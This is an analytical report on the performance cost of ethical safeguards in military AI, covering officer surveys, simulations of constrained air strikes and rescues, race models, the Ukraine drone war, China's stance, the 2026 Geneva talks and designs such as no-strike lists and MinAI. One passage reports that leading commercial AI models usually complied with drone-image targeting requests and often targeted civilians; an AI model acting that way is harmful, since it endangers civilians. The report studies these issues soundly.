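Both guesses may be far too high. The researchers consulted data on American drone strikes, which suggested that about one in eight people killed was a civilian. That figure can include bystanders killed by correctly aimed missiles, so it doesn't measure how often targets are misidentified, but it makes 37 percent look doubtful. The researchers had no comparable data for the autonomous drone.

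The findings may apply beyond the United States. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes a related experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks moved opinion similarly in all four countries, though support was higher overall in China. Telling respondents that the enemy was a terrorist group instead of an aggressive state made no significant difference.

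Serving officers matter more than the public for the adoption of safeguards, and Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has run experiments with them. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) asked American service members about working with AI systems in an imagined war against a near-peer adversary. He varied nine features of these systems, including their use, outcomes and oversight, according to the Modern War Institute, which also published the article. This design lets a researcher estimate how much each feature matters, and it requires some respondents to weigh good results against weak oversight.

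The service members were generally skeptical of such partnerships. Their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and how it was regulated. In October 2023, Lushenko ran the same type of experiment with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, this time about AI that advises on strategic decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that technical, operational and oversight considerations again shaped the officers' trust. Some oversight may therefore make these officers more willing to use a system, even if it slows the system down.

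Trust only imperfectly predicts what officers will do, though. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve systems they do not trust. An officer could tell a researcher that oversight matters a great deal and still approve the weapon that has less of it, especially in a war.

### An air strike under three limits

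The most relevant measurement of a performance penalty comes from Istanbul. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained programs to plan air strikes in *Command: Modern Operations*, a wargame that simulates individual aircraft, sensors and missiles. For each mission, the program picks one of 8,640 plans, which combine a time for attacking the air defenses, routes, weapons, decoys and a rule for turning back. The simulator then flies the plan and adds up a score from six weighted items:

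| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of the target value destroyed | +0.40 |
| Share of crewed aircraft that survive | +0.35 |
| Share of the mission that crewed aircraft spend within range of working defenses | −0.10 |
| Expendable aircraft lost, as a share of an allowance (at most 1) | −0.08 |
| Average share of fuel that the surviving crewed aircraft use | −0.05 |
| Release of weapons in time (1 if so, 0 if not) | +0.02 |

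If the strike aircraft stay on the ground, the score is still about 0.34, because everyone survives.

A mission broke the rules if it did any of three things:

- lost more than 10 percent of its crewed aircraft, which in formations of four or six meant losing even one
- brought a surviving crewed aircraft home with less than 15 percent of its fuel
- sent a crewed aircraft into closed airspace

One program simply maximized the score. Another could choose only plans that its risk model rated as unlikely to break a rule, with the aim of keeping violations to 5 percent or less in every scenario. Bagci and colleagues trained each program in three runs of 8,000 simulated missions each, then tested it in five scenarios. The table averages the three runs, with 600 test missions per program in each scenario.

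| Scenario | Score without limits | Score with limits | Violations without limits | Violations with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Pan | 0.663 | 0.679 | 86 | 10 |
| Long Reach | 0.709 | 0.716 | 47 | 5 |
| North Fell | 0.700 | 0.665 | 600 | 1 |
| Basin Ridge | 0.651 | 0.463 | 192 | 0 |
| Narrow Sea | 0.705 | 0.347 | 400 | 0 |
| All five | 0.686 | 0.574 | 1,325 | 16 |

Overall, the limits cut the score by 16 percent and violations by nearly 99 percent, but the effect on the score varied widely. In Salt Pan and Long Reach, the program with limits scored slightly higher than the one without, which is plausible because losing a crewed aircraft also lowers the score. In North Fell, the best routes crossed a closed border, and going around it lowered the score by about 5 percent.

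Nearly all the loss came from Basin Ridge and Narrow Sea, where the program with limits mostly kept its aircraft at home. Yet good plans that broke no rules existed in both places. The program without limits found such plans in three of its six runs there, each scoring about 0.70 with no violations in 200 test missions.

The limited program usually missed these plans because each violation during training stopped it from trying risky plans in that scenario for about 20 missions. In two of its three Basin Ridge runs, it sent the strike aircraft in on only about 60 of 1,200 exploratory missions. Nearly every attack broke a rule, so it stopped attacking. In the third run, it found a good plan early by chance and scored 0.716, better than the unlimited program's best run.

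Most of the measured penalty therefore came from the safeguard that enforced the constraints, not from the constraints themselves. The constraints allowed an effective strike, but the safeguard was too conservative to find it. A human planner who already knew the low-level route through Basin Ridge could presumably have removed most of the loss there.

An example in the same paper shows that even the wording of a rule changes its cost. Suppose that a planner meets two situations equally often and has three options in each:

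- a risky plan that scores 1.0 and breaks a rule 60 percent of the time
- a cautious plan that scores 0.8, never breaks a rule in situation A, and breaks one 10 percent of the time in situation B
- waiting, which scores 0.3 and breaks nothing

If violations may not exceed 5 percent *on average*, the cautious plan is acceptable everywhere and the planner scores 0.80. If the limit applies *in each situation*, the planner must wait in B and averages 0.55. And if nobody has yet shown that the cautious plan is safe in A, the planner waits in both and scores 0.30. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes at least 59 trials without a violation. Officers who had used these three versions would honestly report losses of 20, 45 and 70 percent from what they might all call the 5 percent rule.

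The 16 percent figure is also measured from a score of zero, although staying home earns 0.34. Measured from 0.34, the unlimited program gained 0.346 by flying and the limited one gained 0.234, a loss of 32 percent. The simulation also had no civilians. The survival and fuel limits protect the attacker's own crews, and a commander would want both anyway. Only the closed airspace resembles a rule that an air force might resent.

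### Rules that cost nothing and rules that help

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested rules in Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers food and materials and fights monsters. Players can get food easily by killing cows or more slowly by growing plants. With no rules, their program scored about 37 and killed a harmless creature in 95 percent of games. A strict ban cut the score by roughly 16 percent, to about 31, with every training method they tried. Allowing one killing per game roughly halved the loss. The 16 percent drop matches the air-strike figure only by coincidence, because the two scales are unrelated.

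A different rule forbade killing hostile creatures more than five tiles away. The unrestricted program did this only about 1.4 times in 100,000 steps, so the rule itself did not lower performance. Badly made software for enforcing the rule could still be a burden. In one version, the program learned how bad violations were from past games that contained hardly any, and it came to rate three violations as better than one. It scored about 1.5 points less than a version with a handwritten rule and was no safer, though its results varied so much between runs that the lower score may be noise.

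Two safeguards with similar performance penalties can also differ in how well they work. Singh and colleagues compared three methods with average scores between 34.2 and 35.3. The first had an allowance of one killing per game and exceeded it in 0.4 percent of games. The second exceeded one killing in 1.3 percent of games, and the third did so in 13.8 percent, though it scored slightly higher than the others. A buyer who looked only at average scores would hardly see a difference between the three.

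In Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, a rule sometimes improved performance. The simulation was a rescue mission, though the US Navy helped pay for the work. A vehicle had to collect a particular victim before a deadline and was supposed to stay out of hazard zones. The researchers ran each program on the same 1,000 random maps:

| | Obeys the hazard rule | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|
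| Hazards slow the vehicle down | 81.3% of assigned victims saved | 72.6% |
| Hazards take no extra time | 81.1% | 100% |

The same rule raised the success rate by about 9 percentage points in one setting and lowered it by 19 in the other. Armies also have some rules that help a mission and others that hinder it. A rule that keeps trucks out of a minefield gets more of them to the front, while one that keeps them off a hospital's grounds may only make the trip longer.

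The 19-point loss may come mostly from victims inside hazard zones, which the constrained vehicle would not enter. The zones covered up to a fifth of the map, which is about the share of victims the vehicle failed to save. If so, the loss came from the constraint itself, and a better route planner would not have helped much.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also tested programs with conflicting obligations, which could stop for other victims along the way. A program that followed the hazard rule but stopped for anyone it could usefully help saved the assigned victim only 50.7 percent of the time, even when hazards took no extra time. Another program, which stopped only if it could still reach the assigned victim before the deadline, saved that victim 81.1 percent of the time and rescued more people in total, 1.54 per mission compared with 1.36. In this test, freedom to abandon an order to help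 others reduced the rate of saving the assigned victim more than a fixed prohibition did. An officer who accepts a list of forbidden targets could therefore reasonably object to a machine that decides case by case whether to follow orders.

### A drone that marked targets near bystanders

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores how well an autonomous system follows ethical principles. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded its development. The paper tests the benchmark on a simulated four-rotor drone that searches for military assets, such as mobile radars, and marks them. The 215 test configurations varied the drone's direction of approach, how well the targets were hidden, how many civilians were nearby, and how close they were.

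REBAR reports how difficult the conditions were and how often the drone succeeded in them. The difficulty rating depends on the easiest condition in a run, so a drone that spots a truck through thick fog from a low altitude gets credit only for the low altitude. This keeps a developer from claiming too much based on one hard condition.

The drone recognized military vehicles and civilians well and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should not have, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

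Critics of the ethical governor thought its main problem was that it could not tell a soldier from a civilian. The drone in Diller and colleagues' study could mostly tell them apart, at least in simulation, but marked the target anyway. A simple check could have used information the drone already had to block any mark within a set distance of a recognized civilian. Diller and colleagues did not test the drone with and without such a check, so their results do not show whether it would have reduced performance.

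A buyer who compared only success rates with and without the check would overestimate how much the check reduces performance, because some of the drone's successes involved marks it should never have made.

### How long does human approval take?

None of these simulations had a person approve each attack, although delay is the oldest complaint about safeguards. Army officials said new software used in Project Convergence, a 2020 US Army exercise in Arizona, had cut the time between spotting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, with people still making the decision to fire. If so, human approval took less than 20 seconds, and most of the old delay came from passing information between units. However, the officials were promoting the software, and a prepared range is a favorable place to test it.

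Requiring human approval can even improve performance. In a 2002 laboratory experiment by Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper, people supervised up to four simulated drones. Performance was better when the software needed the operator's consent to act than when it acted unless the operator objected. But four drones is a light load, and the delay from seeking approval depends heavily on load because requests form a queue.

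A standard queueing formula gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that one officer can check 60 targets an hour and that requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour. If the time for each check also varies randomly, the average delay in hours, including the check itself, is

*W* = 1/(60 − λ)

If targets stay exposed for varying periods that average *T*, the share that escapes before approval is about *W*/(*W* + *T*). These are the results for two invented types of target:

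| Requests per hour | Average delay | Lost if targets stay 30 minutes on average | Lost if they stay 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any | 1 minute | 3% | 33% |
| 30 | 2 minutes | 6% | 50% |
| 50 | 6 minutes | 17% | 75% |
| 57 | 20 minutes | 40% | 91% |

The officer does the same one-minute check in every row. A trial with a single drone hunting parked vehicles would show a loss of about 3 percent of targets, while a unit with dozens of drones and fast-moving targets could lose most of its targets. Each result would be accurate but of little use to the other unit. Splitting 50 requests an hour between two officers cuts the average delay from six minutes to less than two.

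The formula leaves out jamming, which would prevent a drone that needs approval from attacking any target until the radio link returned. An estimate of the penalty in a real war would need to include how often jamming occurs, which depends mostly on the enemy.

### From simulation to combat

The percentages from these simulations should not carry over to combat, because the researchers chose the scoring, the maps and the rules. The pattern behind them probably does carry over, and it would apply to a human staff as well. A rule reduced performance only slightly when the program had found another good way to do the job, and a lot when the only good way was forbidden or the program had not found the permitted one.

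Some differences between simulation and war would increase the performance lost to ethical constraints. The simulated air defenses moved at random from one mission to the next, but a real enemy who noticed that strike aircraft never crossed a certain border would put missiles along the other routes. Real sensors also make more mistakes, so a check that relies on them would stop more lawful attacks. Other differences would reduce the loss. Experienced planners already know many of the tactics that Bagci and colleagues' program failed to discover, and many military rules, such as a ban on striking hospitals, may seldom stop anything a commander wanted to do.

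The surveys and the simulations cannot be compared directly, because the survey researchers did not measure any weapon's performance and the simulation researchers did not ask officers what penalty they expected. The nearest comparison from the surveys is between a guess of 37 percent for a piloted drone's errors and a record of about one civilian in every eight deaths, but those figures measure different things. Researchers who studied AI models that refuse military requests counted the refusals but did not measure what officers believed about them.

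Researchers could compare perceived and measured costs directly without much difficulty. They could describe the five air-strike scenarios to a group of officers, ask how much the three limits would lower the program's score in each, and check the answers against the simulator. An officer who guessed 16 percent every time would be right about the average but wrong about all five scenarios. They would resent the limits in Long Reach, where the limits did not lower the score, and be unprepared for Narrow Sea, where they halved it.

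## Does competition with an adversary make safeguards unaffordable?

In the simulations, the enemy did not adapt to the safeguards. A real adversary also decides how far to restrain its own weapons, and a small difference can decide a battle between otherwise equal forces. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of battle in which each side's losses depend on how many enemy weapons are still firing and how often they hit. In this model, if two forces of 100 drones fight to the finish and a safeguard makes one force hit 10 percent less often, that force loses all its drones while its rival still has 32.

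Competition with an adversary is the strongest argument for dropping safeguards. If a rival has gained speed by dropping a safeguard, a force that keeps the same safeguard may lose a war it could have won, and the civilians it meant to protect may end up under the enemy's control.

But in Lanchester's model, the restrained force would narrowly win if it had 106 drones instead of 100. A rich country could probably afford six more drones, but it would struggle if the safeguard stopped nine hits in ten, because it would then need more than three times as many drones as its rival.

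### "Speed wins"

In the January AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it. He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and set up a board to waive rules that no statute requires.

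He did not name a rival that had gained anything by dropping a safeguard. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the race in the White House's 2025 AI plan as primarily with China, but the memo does not mention China. *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* (GovCIO Media) reports that the memo aims to counter adversaries who do not operate under the same constraints, but the memo's text contains no such claim.

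Hegseth was mostly concerned with how quickly the Pentagon adopts software, which is different from how quickly a weapon acts. A month of legal review delays a new targeting program but doesn't slow it down once it is in use. If both sides improve at the same rate, the force stays a month behind. A human approval step slows every attack, though it may not delay the program's delivery.

Abou-Elias and Hartung complain in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth ordered measurements of "mission impact" as well as of deployment speed. But in the public memo he did not order a count of errors or of harm to civilians, so the monthly reports could show how much a safeguard slows deployment or reduces mission impact without showing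 the errors or harm it prevents.

### A game with two states

A game with invented numbers shows when the race argument works. Two states each decide whether to keep a safeguard. A state that drops it gains 3 against a rival that keeps it, and the rival loses 3. Whoever drops it also loses 2 through accidents and civilian harm. If both drop it, their advantages cancel out and only the harm remains. These are the results for one of the states:

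| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps it | 0 | −3 |
| State drops it | 1 | −2 |

Each state does better by dropping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival keeps the safeguard, and −2 instead of −3 if the rival drops it. Both states therefore drop it and end at −2, although both would have ended at 0 by keeping it, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

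Now suppose that the advantage is 1 instead of 3:

| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps it | 0 | −1 |
| State drops it | −1 | −2 |

Keeping the safeguard is now better whatever the rival does, because dropping it benefits a state only if the advantage is larger than the harm of 2. If the true advantage is 1 but both governments believe it is 3, both drop the safeguard and lose 2 without gaining an advantage over each other. If only one of them makes this mistake, each state loses 1, and the better-informed state would lose more by following its rival.

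Governments have badly misjudged their rivals before. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. In September 1961, they estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers. The value of dropping a safeguard is probably even harder to estimate than the size of a rival's arsenal.

Better measurement would not settle every case. A government that cares little about foreign civilians might count the harm as 0.5 instead of 2. It would then drop the safeguard even to gain an advantage of 1, without making a factual error.

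The dilemma also changes if the states choose again every year. With an advantage of 3, a state that drops the safeguard gains 1 a year until its rival notices and does the same, then loses 2 a year. If the rival notices within a year, mutual restraint can last provided each state values next year at least a third as much as this one. If the rival needs five years to notice, that minimum rises to 80 percent. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain for software, which a state can change in secret, than for missile silos, which satellites can photograph.

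*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, the firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race reaches a different conclusion about secrecy. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four main ingredients:

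- **Capability** is a team's skill, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- **Safety level**, *s*, runs from 0 to 1 and is also the chance that the winner's AI does not cause a disaster.
- **Enmity**, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
- **Information** is what the teams know about capability: nothing at all, only their own, or everyone's.

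The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so a team can make up for less skill by taking fewer precautions. Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about capability and one of them lowers its safety level slightly. Its chance of winning rises by 1/*μ* for each unit of safety given up, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this, it has a 1/*n* chance of being the winner that suffers the extra risk. The two effects balance when

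*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for the other two cases. These are some of the chances of disaster that the formulas give:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The same with half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
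| The same as the first row with five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| The same as the first row with *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger falls with less enmity, fewer teams, or a larger *μ*, which makes skill matter more than corner-cutting. Surprisingly, the danger rises when everyone knows who is ahead, because the leader then takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. Secrecy is harmful in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the rivals are trying to sustain restraint over time, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams make a single choice.

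Their teams also know exactly how much they gain by reducing safety. Suppose instead that two bitter rivals face the situation in the last row, where *μ* is 2, but believe that it is 1. Without information about capability, they would choose a safety level of 0.5 even though full safety was in their interest. The chance of disaster would rise from zero to 50 percent, entirely because they overestimated how much safety was reducing their performance.

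The model partly fits weapons procurement. Enmity between armed forces is high, and a program office can save time by testing less. But being first rarely settles the contest, because an army buys many weapons over decades and the side that fields a drone six months later can still win. A faulty drone also mostly harms its owner's troops and the people nearby, while a disaster in the model is equally bad for every team. Finally, any added safety in the model lowers a team's score, whereas some rules in the simulations of rescue missions and air strikes did not reduce performance or even improved it.

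The model in *To regulate or not* (2019) is closer to weapons buying in one respect, because the developer who skips safety bears the risk. Safe developers use extra resources and advance more slowly through a series of rounds. People playing a similar game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) responded to their opponent's previous move and were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when behind.

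States that fall behind may be more patient. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Some highly hostile rivals would use it while still behind. Hegseth wrote that the United States was ahead. If governments behave like the players in the experiment, the countries chasing it should be more tempted to cut safety, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that some of them would hold back.

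### When safety gets cheaper

A later model by Robert Trager and four colleagues directly addresses the tradeoff between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* introduces the model with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to make AI safer and everyone learns of it, but a few years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before. One explanation is that competitors spent the savings on performance.

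*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which Trager also co-wrote, gives equations for this choice. In a simplified version, a developer divides a budget of 10 between safety and performance, and its safety score is its safety spending divided by its performance spending. Spending 5 on each gives a score of 1. A breakthrough then doubles the effect of safety spending. The developer could keep the same split and score 2, or it could cut safety spending to 3.3, put 6.7 into performance, and still score 1 with a third more performance.

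Air forces followed a similar pattern when they used the accuracy of guided bombs to attack buildings in crowded cities. The tradeoff is not inevitable in weapons, though, because a better camera can help a drone detect both a tank and a bus beside it.

### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, disputes that military competition in AI is an arms race. In a 2021 article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he pointed out that rivals in an arms race normally drive each other to spend far more on weapons than usual, while AI made up less than 1 percent of the US defense budget. Spending has grown since then, but the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget was still only a little over 1 percent of the total.

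Scharre objects to the label, but he still worries that competition will push militaries to rush weapons into service before testing them properly, which could happen even with modest spending. An unreliable weapon may fail when troops depend on it or hit its own side, as Patriot batteries did in 2003, so even a selfish commander has a reason to want tests. In the two-state game, some of the harm of 2 is therefore lost military performance, which a government should count even if it cares only about performance.

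The Trump administration seems partly to accept this. Klare reads its June directives, which demand rigorous testing along with faster adoption, as more cautious than its earlier approach. But a commander's self-interest protects some safeguards better than others. Commanders have a reason to avoid drones that often crash, but they may see a drone that reliably destroys trucks as a success even if some of the trucks were carrying families.

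The advantage from a new technology can also be smaller than its promoters expect. Abou-Elias and Hartung cite the "electronic battlefield" of sensors in the Vietnam War. American generals expected it to transform the war, but the Viet Cong countered it with fairly simple methods. They also cite an official audit of the 1991 Gulf War. Manufacturers and the Pentagon had advertised that one laser-guided bomb would be enough for each target, but aircraft dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target they destroyed. Guided bombs were still a great improvement, and neither case involved dropping a safeguard, so these examples mainly show why early estimates of an advantage should be distrusted.

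Scharre's other concern is that autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis faster than leaders can react. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped send the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points within minutes before it recovered most of the loss. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but there is no similar authority to stop two hostile fleets whose weapons have begun firing at each other. In a 2020 RAND Corporation wargame about a crisis in Asia, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single wargame is weak evidence, but nobody can safely test the risk in practice.

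If the risk of accidental war lowered each state's payoff by a further 2 when both dropped the safeguard, each would end at −4. A state whose rival had dropped the safeguard would then do better to keep it and accept −3 than to drop it too. It would still be tempted to drop the safeguard if its rival kept it, so the danger would not disappear.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that an adversary can make autonomy very valuable. Both armies use small explosive drones steered by radio, and each jams the other's signals. A pilot's signal often fails just as the drone nears its target. Software can lock on to the target the pilot has chosen and steer the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to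 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven.

An army at war could hardly accept a ban on this software. But the pilot still chooses the target, so such a drone is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Ukraine gained most of the advantage while a human still decided on each attack. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fiber, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The fiber limits the drone's range and can snag, but these drones are further evidence that an army can keep human approval despite jamming.

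Some drones may go further. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drone had attacked vehicles on a small scale without a human decision. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. Both reports deserve some caution, because Saker sells its drone and Ukraine is at war with Russia.

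No public comparison exists between drones that pick their own targets and drones that only finish an attack a person has chosen, so nobody outside the two armies can tell whether removing the human decision brings an advantage closer to 3 or to 1. The advantage should be largest against targets that move while a drone is out of contact, such as a missile launcher far behind the front.

### What China says and does

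American officials who speak of a race usually mean a race with China, but China's public position is more restrained than talk of a race suggests. In 2018 China told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. On October 8, 2026, foreign ministry official Sun Xiaobo called at the United Nations for stronger multilateral arms control, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

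The ban that China described in 2018 would have had little effect, because few commanders would want the weapons it covered. It applied only to weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. China also declined to endorse a 2024 document on responsible military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul. But later that year, Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

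China's armed forces are investing in autonomy. They showed uncrewed aircraft and submarines at a parade in September 2025, though a parade reveals little about the software inside them. Defense Secretary Mark Esper said in 2019 that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as able to carry out lethal strikes on their own. An advertisement is weak evidence of what a drone can do, and exports don't show which rules China's own forces follow.

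Chinese experts also worry about unreliable weapons. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 64 Chinese-language journal articles for a 2024 report and found doubts about whether military AI was trustworthy enough to use. None of this establishes that China keeps strong safeguards. But the race argument depends on the premise that China has dropped a safeguard the United States keeps, and public evidence doesn't establish that either.

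### The Geneva talks

If the advantage in the two-state game is 3, both states would gain from an enforceable agreement, because each would end at 0 instead of −2. A government that believes the race argument therefore has a reason to want a treaty. Yet at the review conference of the UN weapons convention in November 2026, the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate one.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during negotiations. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all of the proposal's operative parts. The majority then made repeated concessions during the final night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called on states to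 "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one. In 2023 states asked the expert group only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group must now draft the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, in a statement included in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Campaigners called it the lowest common denominator, with some reason, because any state can still prevent the result from becoming binding.

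The simple race argument alone doesn't easily explain the two governments' opposition. They may doubt that anyone could verify a treaty on software, since inspectors would have to examine code that armies keep secret. They may also think existing law is enough, as Russia argued in Geneva. Or a government may expect to win the race. If the United States gained 3 even when both sides dropped the safeguard, it would end at 1, so it would prefer racing to a treaty that left it at 0. Hegseth's stated aim of "Military AI Dominance" fits that explanation, but it doesn't prove that American diplomats reasoned this way. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

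Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention. A treaty without the United States and Russia could still restrain rivals that both joined it. Such a treaty would be harder to sustain along Russia's border, where five countries have already given up their ban on antipersonnel mines.

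## How can a safeguard be made cheap and its cost visible?

If engineers reduce the performance lost to a safeguard, a state gains less by dropping it. This requires no treaty and no trust in the rival. The buyer also has to know that the loss is small. A loss is legible if it is stated in figures that a buyer or commander can check before deciding, and hardly any of the losses at issue in the disputes of 2026 were stated that way.

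Designers have at least six ways to lower a safeguard's performance penalty or make it legible, and they can combine them.

### Check before the mission

A safeguard adds almost no delay in combat if analysts prepare it before takeoff. They list hospitals, schools and other protected sites, draw a boundary around each, and load the list into the weapon. In flight, the software compares the coordinates of a proposed strike with the list, which takes a fraction of a second and does not require a radio link or the ability to recognize people.

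On October 3, 2015, an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the US military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list, and an electronic fault kept them from receiving messages. The crew meant to hit a different building a few hundred meters away. Storing the list permanently on the aircraft, with software to block fire on anything in it, would probably have prevented the attack without keeping the crew from attacking any lawful target.

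Preparation can still be slow. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that, according to planners, approving a target could take more than 45 days during the 2015 campaign against the Islamic State in Syria. He blamed a rule that required complete certainty, for some targets, that no civilians would be harmed. Palantir has built a tool that searches a circle around a target for schools, hospitals and housing. It could shorten the search, but searching faster doesn't provide the certainty the rule required.

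Stored lists also go out of date, as the strikes on the Chinese embassy and the school in Minab showed, and they can't protect anything that moves. On April 1, 2024, Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza. The army had approved their convoy's route, but the officers who ordered the strikes thought the cars were carrying Hamas gunmen.

### Enforce a few clear prohibitions

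A weapon with a camera can look for protected people and objects as it approaches. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) proposed a deliberately modest version of this safeguard called MinAI, short for minimally-just AI, and contrasted it with Ronald Arkin's more ambitious ethical governor. MinAI uses only a short, fixed list of what the weapon must not attack: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, and people who are surrendering or out of the fight.

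1. People choose the target in the usual way, taking into account any protected objects they know about.
2. As the weapon approaches, its software scans the area that the strike would affect.
3. If it detects a protected object or behavior that the planners did not expect, it aborts the attack.
4. It logs the abort for later review.

The safeguard applies only to unexpected objects, which keeps the performance penalty low. If a commander has already judged a strike near a clinic to be lawful, the weapon won't abort when it detects the clinic, even if the commander's judgment was wrong.

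Schieman's *LAWS and the Law* (2022) gives reasons to prefer a short list. He argues that following abstract rules is much harder for a machine than people realize, because the rules are of many kinds, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation. Recognizing a red cross avoids most of these difficulties. Commercial AI models do not have this restraint built in. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that leading models usually complied when asked to find targets in drone images, and often targeted civilians.

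MinAI reduces military performance very little, partly because it protects so few people. Most civilians carry no emblem, and a family in a truck looks much like any other group in a truck. One of Galliott and Scholz's own examples is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses, but the train carries no protected symbol either. Even when there is a symbol, it may not be visible. The World Central Kitchen cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but Israeli investigators said the drone's camera could not make it out at night.

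Stickers or paint can also fool recognition software. In a 2017 experiment, researchers altered stop signs so that a program classified every one as a speed limit sign. Galliott and Scholz cite another team whose software recognized all the altered signs. That team found that the first had cropped the pictures by hand instead of having the software find the signs. These results show little about how a camera on a fast missile would perform in fog, and Galliott and Scholz call for more research.

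They also suggest that states share their code and test images through legal reviews. A state would need to review an existing weapon again after adding MinAI, because the addition changes how the weapon works. With sharing, poorer countries could adopt the safeguard cheaply, and more people would look for its faults.

### Send only high-stakes cases to a person

Software can approve the easy cases and refer the rest to an officer. A strike on a tank in an empty field might need only an automatic check, while a strike on a tank beside an apartment building would wait for the officer's decision.

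A delay budget adds up the time that each step takes. In this invented one, the automatic check takes 0.2 seconds and human confirmation takes 8 seconds. If an officer confirms every case, each attack waits

0.2 + 8 = 8.2 seconds

If the software refers only 15 percent of cases, the average delay is

0.2 + 0.15 × 8 = 1.4 seconds

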